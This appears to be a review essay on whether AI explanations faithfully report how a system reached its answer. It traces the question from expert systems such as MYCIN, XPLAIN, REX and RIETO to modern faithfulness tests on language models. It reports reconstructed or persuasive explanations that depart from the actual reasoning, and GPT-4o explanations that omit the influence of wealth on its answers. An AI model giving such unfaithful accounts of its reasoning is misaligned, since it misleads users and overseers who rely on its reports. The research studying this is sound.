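In a sample dialogue, the user asks "why?" twice after this suggestion. EES first answers that it is trying to make the program easier to maintain by replacing SETQ with SETF. Its second answer gives the definition and the difference between the two commands. MYCIN would have interpreted the second "why?" as a question about the next goal up. EES can interpret it as a question about its own last statement because it plans each explanation and records its purpose. When the user replies "Huh?" to a definition, EES consults this record and tries an example instead.

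Paris writes that these explanations are "always guaranteed to be accurate" because they come from the same knowledge bases as the program. That is a reasonable claim about how the program writer reached its suggestion. It doesn't extend to whether SETF makes programs easier to maintain, and Paris acknowledges that some readers may disagree. On that point, the system ultimately relies on a definition that its developers chose. Seeing the definition is useful to someone who objects, because it shows exactly what to dispute, but the system provides no evidence for it.

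The group built only demonstration-size systems: this one, one for diagnosing faults in local computer networks, and one for cardiologists working in intensive care. These don't show whether people could write and maintain so much explicit knowledge for a large program.

### NEOMYCIN and the order of questions

Clancey also wanted reasons for the order of MYCIN's questions, which often depended only on how its rules were numbered. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger reworked MYCIN's knowledge and diagnostic strategy to make them suitable for teaching. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes how the new program explained what it was doing.

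NEOMYCIN's strategy consists of 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 meta-rules for carrying them out. Each meta-rule has a condition and an action, which may be to ask a question, apply a medical rule or start another task. None of the tasks or meta-rules mentions medicine. For example, one meta-rule has the program ask about any feature that characterizes the finding it is considering. The medical knowledge base separately records that severity is such a feature of headache.

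In a printed consultation, a patient has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN asks how severe the headache is, and the user types WHY. The program answers that it is trying to characterize the information it has just obtained and develop its list of possible diagnoses, and that severity characterizes headaches. The user can also ask for an abstract version, which states the general rule without mentioning headaches. Typing WHY again moves the explanation up to the task above, which is to consider every recent finding thoroughly.

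Later the program asks whether Mary has a fever, and then whether a biopsy has ever found granulomas, which are small clusters of immune cells. Both questions come from the task of testing a hypothesis. NEOMYCIN explains the first by saying that fever is strongly associated with infection, and the second by saying that granulomas make tuberculosis more likely. When it asks whether Mary has recently been in hospital, it explains that it is looking generally into her medical history. These explanations let a doctor distinguish a routine question from one aimed at a particular disease. MYCIN's WHY command could not show this difference because it always answered with a rule.

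NEOMYCIN's account of its strategy is faithful because the tasks and meta-rules actually choose the questions. As the program runs, it records each task, the hypothesis or finding the task applied to, and the meta-rules that succeeded, and its explanations draw on this record. Hasling and colleagues found that the method worked only where tasks and meta-rules fully controlled the program. It couldn't adequately explain decisions that remained hidden in ordinary functions or in chains of medical rules. The group later rewrote two of MYCIN's functions, for acquiring data and for applying rules, as tasks and meta-rules.

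NEOMYCIN still could not justify the strategy itself. It could report that it asks general questions before specific ones, but could not explain why that is a good way to diagnose an illness. Hasling and colleagues left justifications for the meta-rules, and for their order, to future work.

### True reasons, false reasons and working programs

A good reason for one step doesn't guarantee good advice. The old Digitalis Advisor checked for hypoxemia (low blood oxygen), but Swartout had not yet added hypoxemia to XPLAIN's domain model. A patient with the condition would therefore not get a reduced dose for it, even though everything XPLAIN printed about calcium and potassium was true.

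A mistake in a number could be just as hard to see. If a developer typed 0.08 instead of 0.8, a dose of 0.25 would fall to 0.02, and the answer to "why?" would stay the same. The doctor could find the error by asking how the program had reduced the dose, because XPLAIN answers with the formula and its numbers. Doctors therefore need the record of what the program did as well as the reason for the rule.

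A program can also work when the reason given for its rule is false. In Clancey's example, a low glucose level in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord suggests bacterial meningitis rather than fungal or viral meningitis. Medical students remembered this by thinking of "bacteria eating glucose". Biological research has discredited that explanation, but low glucose is still a sign of bacterial meningitis. A program with the rule would diagnose patients equally well whether it stored the mnemonic, the correct biology or no justification.

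Suppose a developer enters the mnemonic as a fact in a domain model like XPLAIN's. The program writer uses it to derive a check on glucose, and the finished program tells doctors that bacteria consume the glucose. This justification is false about the disease, but it correctly reports how the program writer derived the check, so whether a reason is true is a separate question from whether it shaped the program.

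The wording of an explanation can blur the difference between what a program does and what is true in medicine. For users who understand the system, NEOMYCIN's explanations use the term "triggers", meaning that a finding prompts the program to consider a hypothesis. For medical users, NEOMYCIN replaces this with "is strongly associated with", which turns a description of the program's behaviour into a claim about medicine. The claim is true for fever and infection, but it could mislead if a developer had set a trigger because a disease was too dangerous to miss. MYCIN's builders gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burn patients for that reason.

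### Derived reasons and attached reasons

XPLAIN's design suggests a way to test whether a reason shaped the program. If someone deletes the link between calcium and automaticity from the domain model and reruns the program writer, the new program won't check calcium, because calcium no longer fits the domain rationale. XPLAIN uses the reason to derive the code, whereas MYCIN's written justifications were only attached to its rules and had no effect on its consultations.

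XPLAIN's program writer finishes its work before the first patient arrives, as Swartout notes, and the resulting program doesn't change during a consultation. The causal argument therefore explains how the calcium check got into the program, but the program doesn't work through that argument for each patient. If someone later edits the finished code by hand, or changes the domain model without running the program writer again, the reason may no longer match the code. XPLAIN also accepts parts that a programmer has written by hand. It can translate these into English but can't justify them, because it has no derivation for them.

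An explanation can be merely attached to a rule even when a program generates it. Clancey wrote a program to remove screening and context clauses from MYCIN's meningitis rules. It also explained the rules by fitting them to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholic rule, it printed the medical reasons given earlier. This output resembles XPLAIN's, but the rules existed before the program explained them, and MYCIN would have run the same way if the account of infection had been wrong.

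Clancey considered whether MYCIN should reason through the causal story, which would have made the explanation faithful. He thought this would often work badly. Doctors usually can't confirm every step of an infection, and they often identify an organism before they work out how it entered the body. Causal principles help them check or summarize a diagnosis, but experts tend to diagnose meningitis through weak associations between findings and diseases. XPLAIN partly avoids this conflict by doing the causal reasoning while it writes the program, so the finished program doesn't have to repeat it for every patient.

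Swartout also considered working backwards from an existing program to the principles that would explain it, which might work even for programs that nobody had designed to be explained. He expected this to require as much knowledge as XPLAIN already needed, and it would have to infer the reasons from code that might support more than one interpretation. For example, the age condition in MYCIN's alcoholic rule could be medical evidence or a way to avoid a pointless question, and the code alone doesn't show which.

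### Clancey's second thoughts

A decade after his analysis of MYCIN, Clancey revised his view of what a justification is in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993). His group had originally regarded a justification as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. They thought experts had knowledge stored in their heads, which programmers would write down accurately and pass on to users. By 1993 he saw a knowledge base as a model that people construct, and found that the earlier view had distorted how they construct it.

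Clancey now called the justifications "post-hoc design rationales". They help people later understand why someone wrote a rule and improve it, but they don't prove that the rule is correct. Because people can produce any number of rationalizations for or against a rule as circumstances change, he thought a useful rationale should record what went wrong when people used the rule's previous version.

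This view fits his earlier observation that physicians struggled to justify rules they believed and followed. If they were working out their reasons when asked, a stored justification might not even be faithful to how the expert had thought.

Clancey still defended separating strategy from medical facts, though he now called NEOMYCIN's strategy "domain-general" rather than independent of any domain. He also saw a drawback to spelling out the reasons behind a strategy. A program could replace the advice to ask general questions first with the conditions that make it sensible, such as the doctor being in a hurry and the specific finding being rare. But it would need more information, and might fail to apply the advice in other situations where it would help.

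"Post-hoc" fits XPLAIN less well than it fits MYCIN, because XPLAIN's program writer used the reasons to write the new code. Still, Swartout was mostly trying to reproduce a program that already worked. His principles accurately record how XPLAIN derived the new calcium check, but not how the original designers arrived at theirs. When the principles did not support the way the old program handled myxedema, he changed it, so they were not simply rationalizations of that program.

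Clancey wrote that if he had held his later view in 1975, he would have tried MYCIN itself in the medical school before building a tutoring program around its rules. He would have challenged students to find new cases that defeated it and to explain why it failed.

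## Did the expert-system era separate true accounts from convincing ones?

Expert-system researchers distinguished a report of how a program reached its answer from an argument that would convince a user that the answer was correct, but they disagreed about which one users needed. One camp wanted every explanation to come from the knowledge the program had used to solve the problem. The other let a separate process build the explanation after the program had finished, and called this reconstructive explanation.

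The camps overlapped. In 1988 Cécile Paris wrote a workshop paper with Michael Wick and William Thompson that contrasted a program's line of reasoning, the steps by which it reached its answer, with its line of explanation, the steps it presents to the user. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) put accuracy about the program's reasoning first on its list of requirements.

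### Fidelity and the case against canned text

The simplest way to make a program explain itself is canned text, the stored messages described earlier. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, cite a program Bleich published in 1972 for evaluating disorders of the body's salts and acidity. Its source code contained answers to anticipated questions, and the program displayed the matching answer with some values from the case. Lacave and Diez say the main problem with canned text is that nobody can foresee every question users might ask a program of realistic size.

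Swartout objected that such messages can go out of date. This fault is more serious than a missing answer for anyone who relies on the explanation, because users notice a missing answer but can't tell by looking that an answer is outdated.

Moore and Paris turned this objection into their first requirement, which they called fidelity. Under it, an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning if users are to trust it. To ensure this, the program must generate its text directly from the knowledge it uses to solve problems, which rules out templates and canned text.

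Most of their other eight requirements concern the user. Explanations should sound natural, take account of what the user knows and offer an alternative if the user doesn't understand. Moore and Paris also wanted explanations to persuade. In the earlier example of advice to replace SETQ with SETF, the explanation planner starts with the goal of getting the user to adopt the change. It then looks for an aim it shares with the user, here ease of maintenance. The knowledge base records many differences between the two commands, but the planner mentions only the one relevant to this aim. It then defines "generalized variable" because its record of the user's knowledge shows that the term is new to them.

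The wish to persuade therefore determines which facts the explanation includes and in what order, but every fact must come from the knowledge base. Such an explanation could leave out a disadvantage of SETF, but it could not add an advantage that the knowledge base lacks.

However, an explanation can satisfy Moore and Paris's rule and still misreport a case. If a program has 500 rules and uses 12 of them, an explanation that cites a thirteenth draws on the right knowledge base but misstates what the program did. Moore and Paris partly addressed this by including a history of what the program ran among the sources an explanation facility needs. Their rule works only if the facility consults that history whenever a user asks what the program did.

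An explanation could be faithful without printing every step. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, by Wallis and Shortliffe, describes a prototype from the early 1980s that shortened its explanations to suit the user. In the paper's example, a chain of eight concepts leads from hyperparathyroidism (overactive parathyroid glands) to kidney stones, and each concept has a complexity score. For a user who rates their own expertise at 3 out of 10, the program mentions only the two ends of the chain and the concepts with scores from 3 to 5. It prints that hyperparathyroidism causes high blood calcium, which causes kidney stones. If the user asks for more detail, the upper limit rises to 7, and the program adds the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine.

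Each shortened statement follows from the longer chain, so the explanation omits steps without replacing them with others. But one omitted link, from calcium in the urine to calcium-based stones, had a certainty factor of only 0.5. A user who reads that high blood calcium causes kidney stones can't tell that part of the connection is so weak.

### Building the explanation separately

Wick and Thompson (1989) complained that existing explanations were little more than a trace of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system better than the people who used it. They argued that editing the trace would not be enough, because an effective explanation often has to reorganize the line of reasoning substantially and add information. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem for a program to solve.

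They put this into practice in REX, a prototype described in Wick and Thompson (1992), *Reconstructive expert system explanation*. According to Lacave and Diez, the expert system first solves the problem and produces a set of clues about its reasoning. A filter chooses which clues to pass to the explanation module. That module searches its own knowledge of the subject for concepts that connect and justify the clues. Another module puts the result into English.

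An invented case shows how the two lines can differ. A garage program concludes that a car has a clogged fuel filter because the engine splutters and a test has ruled out the ignition. The filter between the program and its explanation module passes on the spluttering and the conclusion, but not the ignition test. The module's explanation is that a clogged fuel filter starves the engine of petrol, which makes it splutter, and that fuel filters often clog at the car's mileage. All of this may be true, and a driver will probably find it more helpful than the trace. But the program never used the mileage, and the explanation leaves out the ignition test that the conclusion depended on, so the driver wouldn't know to recheck that test if the mechanic had done it badly.

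REX could stay closer to the trace than this. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, report that its explanations could be coupled more or less closely to the trace to suit different audiences. Fidelity was therefore adjustable in REX, whereas Moore and Paris required it of every explanation.

Kühn and Birk also noticed an inconsistency in Wick and Thompson's account, which defined explanation as an operation that takes a system's working as input and produces a description of it. Kühn and Birk thought this definition described trace-based explanation well but was misleading for the reconstructive kind, which need not describe the system's working at all.

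### RIETO and the question of deception

Kühn and Birk's own tool, RIETO, went further than REX and did not use the trace. It explains plans for shaping metal parts on a lathe, which spins the metal against a cutting tool. A plan specifies a series of cuts, with the tool, speed, feed and depth for each. RIETO's inputs are the description of the job, the finished plan, and a knowledge base that links formal rules to the textbook passages and expert remarks they came from.

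When a user selects a value in the plan, such as a cutting speed, and asks "Why?", RIETO looks for a single rule to serve as the answer. It applies four criteria in turn:

1. The rule must draw a conclusion about the cutting speed, even if it recommends a different speed from the one in the plan.
2. The rule's conditions must hold for this job.
3. The rule's recommendations must fit the whole plan. A rule that calls for a speed below 800 and a feed below 0.8 doesn't support a speed of 500 if the feed in the plan is 1.0.
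4. If several rules remain, RIETO prefers the one most specific to the case.

RIETO then displays the written version of the chosen rule. In a sample session, a user asks why a cutting tool has an insert of size 15. RIETO answers that cuts with a medium chip section should use a square insert of that size. If the user asks why this rule holds and where it came from, RIETO gives the title of a basic textbook on lathe work.

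This answer may be excellent advice, but it contains no information about how the planning program chose the insert. Kühn and Birk point out that RIETO can also justify plans made by the user or by a human expert, so two identical plans for the same job would get the same explanation even if a program made one and a person made the other. They therefore left a "How?" command out of RIETO on principle.

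RIETO uses the same knowledge base as the planning program but doesn't report what that program did, so a shared knowledge base doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. Because RIETO displays text that people wrote and linked to the formal rules, its explanations can also go out of date, as canned text can.

Kühn and Birk asked whether such explanations deceive the user. They considered the objection that a convincing explanation may be of little use without a guarantee that the program applied the knowledge it displays and will apply it to similar problems. They agreed that this objection is justified for developers, who need a trace to check that the program works correctly, but argued that what matters for users is whether the plan is good.

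Kühn and Birk supported this by comparing three solutions: the one that works best in practice, the one the program produced, and the one for which the explanation tool has the most convincing arguments. A user needs the last two to be close to the first, and how close they are to each other matters less. Kühn and Birk also expected the third solution to be better than the second, because the tool examines one value at a time and can use all the knowledge relevant to it, while the program has to ignore some knowledge to finish a whole plan.

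Some of RIETO's behaviour does fit this defence, because a tool designed only to win acceptance would not report weaknesses in the plan. If every applicable rule supports a cutting speed other than the one in the plan, RIETO reports that it can't justify the plan's speed and lists those rules. If a user suggests another value and all the applicable rules support it, RIETO reports that the user's value is better.

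The defence is still incomplete. Kühn and Birk assumed that the explanation tool's solution would be better and reported no test of this. They described the tool as an independent check on the plan, but a mistaken rule in the shared knowledge base could cause errors in both programs. They also did not answer the part of the objection about future problems. A machinist who asks about one plan may want to know whether to rely on the program for the next. Good arguments for the first plan don't settle that, just as, in the earlier hospital example, a fever and low oxygen would not reveal that the model relied on the hour of the blood test.

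RIETO would have been easier to defend as a second opinion. An independent argument for a cutting speed is evidence that the speed is right, however the planning program chose it. The argument misleads only when the user takes it for an explanation of how the program chose that speed.

### The argument from human experts

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, gave the fullest argument for allowing the two lines to differ. Citing a 1984 book by the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, Wick says that experts who have solved a problem can't remember many of the details of how they did it. When asked to explain, they reconstruct an account from what they do remember and from other knowledge, such as textbooks. Wick considers human explanations to be of high quality, perhaps partly because experts are free to reconstruct them this way, and concludes that researchers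 should give expert systems the same ability.

The first two premises have good support. Clancey's physicians seemed to work out their reasons only when asked. The best-known psychological evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and almost all denied that it could have affected them.

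Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation think of a plausible reason for their choice and report that, rather than looking back at what happened in their minds. The report is often correct, because the plausible reason is often the real one. It is wrong when the real cause is something nobody would think of, like the position of the stockings.

This evidence supports Wick's claim that people reconstruct, but it undermines his third premise, which depends on what makes an explanation good. Experts may well give good explanations if a good one teaches the listener about the subject. A doctor who explains why steroids make certain infections likelier is helpful even if this wasn't what led to the diagnosis. But if a good explanation must correctly report what led to the decision, the stockings study is a reason to doubt that experts give them. Wick's argument works only with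 the first meaning, and it doesn't settle whether users who ask a program for its reasons want the second. Even as teaching, human explanations are not uniformly good, since Clancey found the physicians' justifications slow and tentative.

Ericsson and Simon's view was more precise than Wick's use of it. They argued that people can give useful reports of their thoughts by speaking aloud while they work on a problem. They were much more cautious about asking people later why they did something, because people may infer the answers. They thought the best remedy for poor memory was to record the thinking as it happens.

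Expert systems already record their reasoning as they run. MYCIN's history tree, for example, recorded each rule as the program tried it. People reconstruct their reasoning because they lack such a record, so the comparison with human experts is no reason to ignore the record when it exists.

A better reason for an explanation to depart from the program's strategy is that the strategy may be too complicated for a particular user. Wick suggested that the explanation could then present a more understandable approach, but he did not say that the program should tell the user about the substitution. Suppose a program weighs 40 findings against one another to choose a diagnosis, and the explanation presents a three-step textbook argument for the same diagnosis. A doctor who rejects one of the three steps may wrongly conclude that the program's diagnosis is unsupported, while a doctor who accepts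 all three may trust the program to reason this way about the next patient.

Chandrasekaran (1990), in *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving*, distinguished two ways a program can produce the content of an explanation. The first is "introspecting", which means examining a record of the program's own problem solving or the knowledge it used. The second is "concocting" a justification that makes the decision plausible, regardless of how the program made it. Chandrasekaran thought concocting was necessary when a program has no record of its reasoning, or when the record is irrelevant or incomprehensible to users. His group at Ohio State University concentrated on introspection.

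He compared concocted justifications to mathematical proofs, which persuade readers without necessarily showing how the mathematician found the theorem. A reader can check each step of a proof, and a valid proof establishes the theorem however it was discovered. Medical and engineering arguments usually give weaker support for their conclusions. A doctor can often make a plausible case for each of two competing diagnoses, so a plausible case for the program's choice doesn't show that the choice is right. Users in these fields therefore have more reason to ask how the program chose.

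### Persuasion as a purpose

Much of the field openly regarded persuasion as one purpose of explanation. Wallis and Shortliffe included persuading users that unexpected advice is appropriate in their list of purposes, and Chandrasekaran and Southwick included much the same in theirs.

This doesn't show that these writers confused persuasion with accuracy. Wallis and Shortliffe also required explanations to represent the program's reasoning adequately. A doctor ought to be persuaded of unexpected advice if it is correct, and an accurate explanation may persuade them. The purposes conflict only when the accurate explanation is unpersuasive or the advice is wrong, and none of these lists sets out which purpose should then come first.

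The vocabulary made the conflict harder to see. Clancey used "explain" and "justify" as synonyms in his analysis of MYCIN's rules. He noted that he mainly meant making something clear, not showing it to be right, so he was aware of the difference. He was also discussing how to explain a rule, and there the two meanings largely coincide because people want to know why the rule is sound. The meanings differ when someone asks why the program reached a particular conclusion.

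Clancey also thought that an explanation satisfied a listener only if it connected with ideas the listener already had. Most people are content to hear that tetracycline discolours children's teeth, and don't ask about the chemistry or why people dislike black teeth. Clancey assumed that the causal argument should usually be accurate as well, but a false explanation can also connect with familiar ideas, as the mnemonic about bacteria eating glucose did.

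When researchers tested explanations on users, they mostly measured acceptance. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system in a laboratory. The system offered three types of explanation: traces, justifications and accounts of its strategy. They measured how the auditors' beliefs about the conclusions changed. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed attitudes the most.

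This result supports Clancey and Swartout's complaint that traces omit something users want, though a sample of only 20 auditors is weak evidence about users in general. It provides no evidence about fidelity, because the experiment measured what the auditors believed. That is why a simulated system was sufficient, and why a justification unconnected to a program's actual reasoning could have scored just as well.

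Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions are consequential, depend on judgement, and are hard to verify. A convincing but wrong explanation would do the most harm in those fields, because users couldn't quickly discover the mistake.

Other user studies support this. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, a dissertation, found that including justifications improved users' opinions of a system broadly, including their ratings of how easy it was to use. The justifications had not changed its ease of use, so such ratings are a poor guide to the quality of an explanation. In *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, Arnold, Herbert and colleagues later found that insolvency professionals (64 senior and 82 junior) followed a system's recommendations more often when explanations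 were available. That is an improvement only if the recommendations were better than the professionals' own judgement.

Southwick suggested a more demanding measure, which judges an explanation by whether it enables the user to act on a conclusion or refute it, because the user must understand the conclusion well enough to take responsibility for acting on it. An experiment using this measure would include some wrong advice and count how often the explanations helped people reject it. An explanation that made people more likely to accept both good and bad advice would do well in a study of acceptance but badly in this one.

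Southwick's measure would not test fidelity directly either. RIETO might help a machinist reject a poor cutting speed without revealing anything about how the planning program chose it.

Southwick also discussed work by Joshi and Webber on answers that are true but misleading. Their example is a student who asks, "Can I drop CS557?" A bare "yes" may be true but unhelpful if taking an "incomplete" for the course would serve the student better. Listeners often assume that a speaker has mentioned everything relevant, so a program that predicts its answer will give a false impression should change the answer to prevent it. Joshi and Webber were concerned with answers about the world, but the same principle would have required a program that gave a reconstructed explanation to disclose that its actual reasoning was different.

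### What the field understood and did not measure

Writers in the expert-system era did recognize that an argument for an answer can be convincing without describing how the program reached it. Moore and Paris required explanations to reflect the program's reasoning, Chandrasekaran distinguished reporting a decision from concocting support for it, and Kühn and Birk asked whether a reconstructed explanation deceives its reader.

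Researchers did not adopt this understanding as a shared standard. Wick reported that at workshops in 1988 and 1990 they had argued heatedly over whether explanation was a problem-solving task in its own right. By the 1993 workshop most participants supported the idea, and he described a growing acceptance of reconstructive techniques. The workshop concluded that, for some classes of user, these techniques could answer comparative questions, such as why the program had not reached another conclusion, without consulting the program's method.

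Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues compared the two approaches in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998) and raised practical objections to both. They reported that developers had been slow to adopt frameworks such as EES because these required them to write abstract knowledge that seemed unnecessary for getting answers. They objected that REX had to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning to build an explanation, but not that the repeated reasoning might differ from the original.

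Their alternative was a compromise that kept the explanation tied to the actual run but simplified it. In a program that recommended computer security measures, the expert system filled in a second representation as it reasoned, and the explanation drew on that. The designers had based this representation on how a human expert explained the program's reasoning to non-experts. For example, the reasoning program related a defence to its location, the damage it prevented, where it prevented that damage, and what could defeat it. The explanation kept only the link between the defence and the damage, so a reader would learn why the program recommended the defence but might not learn when the defence would fail.

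By 2004, fidelity had become even less prominent. Lacave and Diez defined a good explanation as one that the receiver can understand, learns from and finds satisfactory. They classified systems by what they explained, how they presented it and how well they adapted to the user. Their table of properties has no entry for whether an explanation matches what the program did. The closest requirement is that the receiver learn something, but a reader of RIETO's explanations can learn a good deal about lathes without learning anything about the planner's decisions.

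Both camps lacked a way to measure fidelity, and this was their most important omission. Moore and Paris tried to guarantee fidelity through design, and reported no comparison between their explanations and the program's behaviour. They called for empirical tests, but of different ways to plan the text. Wick, and Kühn and Birk, didn't measure how far their explanations departed from the program's reasoning either.

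Kühn and Birk came close to making this distinction with their three solutions, since they discussed the distance between the program's solution and the one the explanation tool favoured. But a distance of zero would not make the explanation faithful, because two methods can reach the same cutting speed by different reasoning. Researchers who extracted rules from neural networks in the 1990s did score how often the rules and the network gave the same answer, but that score has the same limitation.

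A more direct test was possible because the expert system kept a trace. Researchers could have counted how many steps in a reconstructed explanation the program had taken, and how many of the program's decisive steps the explanation left out. They could also have removed a rule that the explanation cited, rerun the case and checked whether the conclusion changed. Both tests would have been much easier to run on a program with a few hundred readable rules than on a neural network. But people who generated explanations from the program's own knowledge saw little need for such tests, and those who built explanations separately did not think users needed faithful ones.

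## How faithfulness is tested

Researchers commonly test the faithfulness of a learned model's explanations by changing the input and seeing how the output changes. The model has no written rules to remove before rerunning a case, and *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes that researchers usually don't know what reasoning led to its answer.

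### Deletion tests

Deletion tests suit explanations that pick out parts of the input, such as highlighted words. If those words drove the output, removing them should change it (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should preserve it (sufficiency).

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, illustrate the second with a film review, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model scores it 0.78 for being positive, and the explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". With only those two words the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. The highlighted words therefore retain this share of the signal:

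(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

Randomly chosen words might do as well as the ones an explanation highlights, so Basu and Chakraborty compare each explanation with 50 random selections of the same size. If the explanation does better than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. They applied this test to two highlighting methods, seven language models and four English datasets. In 18 of the 56 combinations, the win rate was below 50%, which is worse than chance.

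The random comparison matters because deleting words produces text unlike the model's training data. The output for "gorgeous seductive" may change because the text isn't a normal sentence, rather than because the model relied on the deleted words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues for using altered inputs that still resemble the training data.

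Basu and Chakraborty tried replacing the unhighlighted words with words from other examples. In the film review, the retained share then falls to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%. The largest gap in their experiments was for Llama 3.2 on a task of comparing two sentences, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. They recommend reporting both results and giving more weight to a verdict when the two agree.

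Deletion can also miss a cause when another cause would produce the same result. In the earlier *E. coli* example, removing either MYCIN rule alone would not stop a later rule from running, so a researcher who checked only whether the later rule ran would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of highlighting generally assume that each part of the input contributes independently.

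### Counterfactual tests

Researchers use counterfactual tests to find causes that an explanation leaves out. They change part of the input and, if the output changes too, check whether the explanation mentions that part.

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, tested models that write a short explanation with each answer. In one example, the model had to compare a description of a musician in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It answered that the description neither supported nor contradicted the sentence. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to a contradiction, but the explanation was that a man is not a tall person, with no mention of the colour.

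Atanasova and colleagues looked for inserted words that changed a model's answer but went unmentioned in its explanation. They trained another model to propose insertions and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. Together, the two methods found such words in up to 59% of a dataset's test cases. This figure depends on how well the search works and covers only explanations of the altered inputs, so it isn't an overall rate of unfaithfulness. An inserted word might also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues thought this was rare but did not test it.

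Another test builds new inputs from the reasons in an explanation. This is the equivalent, for written explanations, of keeping only the highlighted words. One model explained a neutral answer by writing that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. When given the sentences "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second followed from the first, so its stated reason did not lead to its original answer.

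An explanation that cites a missing fact can be tested by adding that fact. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, studied cases where a language model said it rejected an option because its profile lacked a particular fact. One model rejected a film, saying the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length had no effect.

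The wider results were mixed. In one of three sets of trials, adding the missing fact changed the model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the other two sets did not confirm this. In one set, an irrelevant sentence had more effect when Rastogi added it to the rejected option than to an option the model had not mentioned. Without these comparisons, a researcher could mistake the effect of editing a profile for evidence that the stated reason mattered.

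### Comparing effects with mentions

Finding one cause that an explanation left out doesn't show how faithful a model's explanations are overall. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score that compares each concept's effect on the answer with how often the explanations cite it. A concept is a factor in the question, such as a job applicant's age.

The causal effect of a concept *C* in a question *x* is

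CE(*x*, *C*) = the average, over every alternative value *c′*, of D( P(answer | *x* with *C* changed to *c′*) ‖ P(answer | *x*) )

Here P is the probability the model gives to each possible answer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another. D is zero if changing the concept leaves the probabilities the same.

The explanation-implied effect is

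EE(*x*, *C*) = the average, over every value *c* including the original, of P(the explanation implies that *C* mattered | *x* with *C* set to *c*)

The faithfulness of the explanations for *x* is the Pearson correlation between CE and EE across the question's concepts. It is close to 1 if the explanations cite concepts roughly in proportion to their effects, and negative if they tend to cite concepts with smaller effects more often. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions.

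To estimate these quantities, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one of them changed or removed. They collected 50 responses to each version from the model under test. Fifty responses give only a rough estimate of the probabilities, and most questions contain few concepts, so calculating the result separately for each question would be unreliable.

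They therefore used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates the effects for all the questions together, so each question's estimate also draws on data from the others. The model assumes that concepts of the same kind, such as social identity, have effects of similar size across a dataset, though the direction may differ. A second hierarchical model estimates the correlations in the same way.

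One test question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. When asked which man is generally incompetent, GPT-4o almost always chose "Undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous.

| Concept | Causal effect (CE) | Explanation-implied effect (EE) |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
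| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The correlation between these two columns is about −0.5. The pooled estimate is −0.34, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28, so the score for this one question is very uncertain. The effect of wealth is clearer. When the question no longer mentioned wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help, although his actions were still as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid judgements about social groups, and that its explanations did not reveal this.

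Matton and colleagues used only 30 questions from each dataset, GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes in its rewriting, and the method can fail when concepts are correlated. A single score also doesn't show what the explanations hide. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4o on this dataset (0.75 against 0.56), but its explanations hid social bias more often.

### Planting a known cause

Researchers can build a known cause into a model so that they don't have to infer it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment that added a patch to some of the dog pictures in a training set, then put the same patch on pictures of ships. As the share of patched dogs rose, the model's accuracy on patched ships fell, which showed that it relied on the patch. A good explanation of those errors should point to the patch.

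A model may not use a cause that researchers plant in its training data, so they need to check whether it does. *Hide and Seek* (2026) accounts for different degrees of reliance by adding a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of each class's training images, in steps of 10%, and training a separate model at each level. An explanation method passes if its scores change in step with the models' reliance on the block. Passing is only modest evidence that the method is faithful for ordinary models, because the causes of their outputs may be much harder to isolate than a coloured block.

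Faithfulness tests also need to be evaluated. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a test's diagnosticity as the probability that it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. To measure this, researchers need pairs in which they already know which explanation is more faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations by giving two copies of a model different false facts. For example, one copy might learn that the singer Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked if she is a singer, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second.

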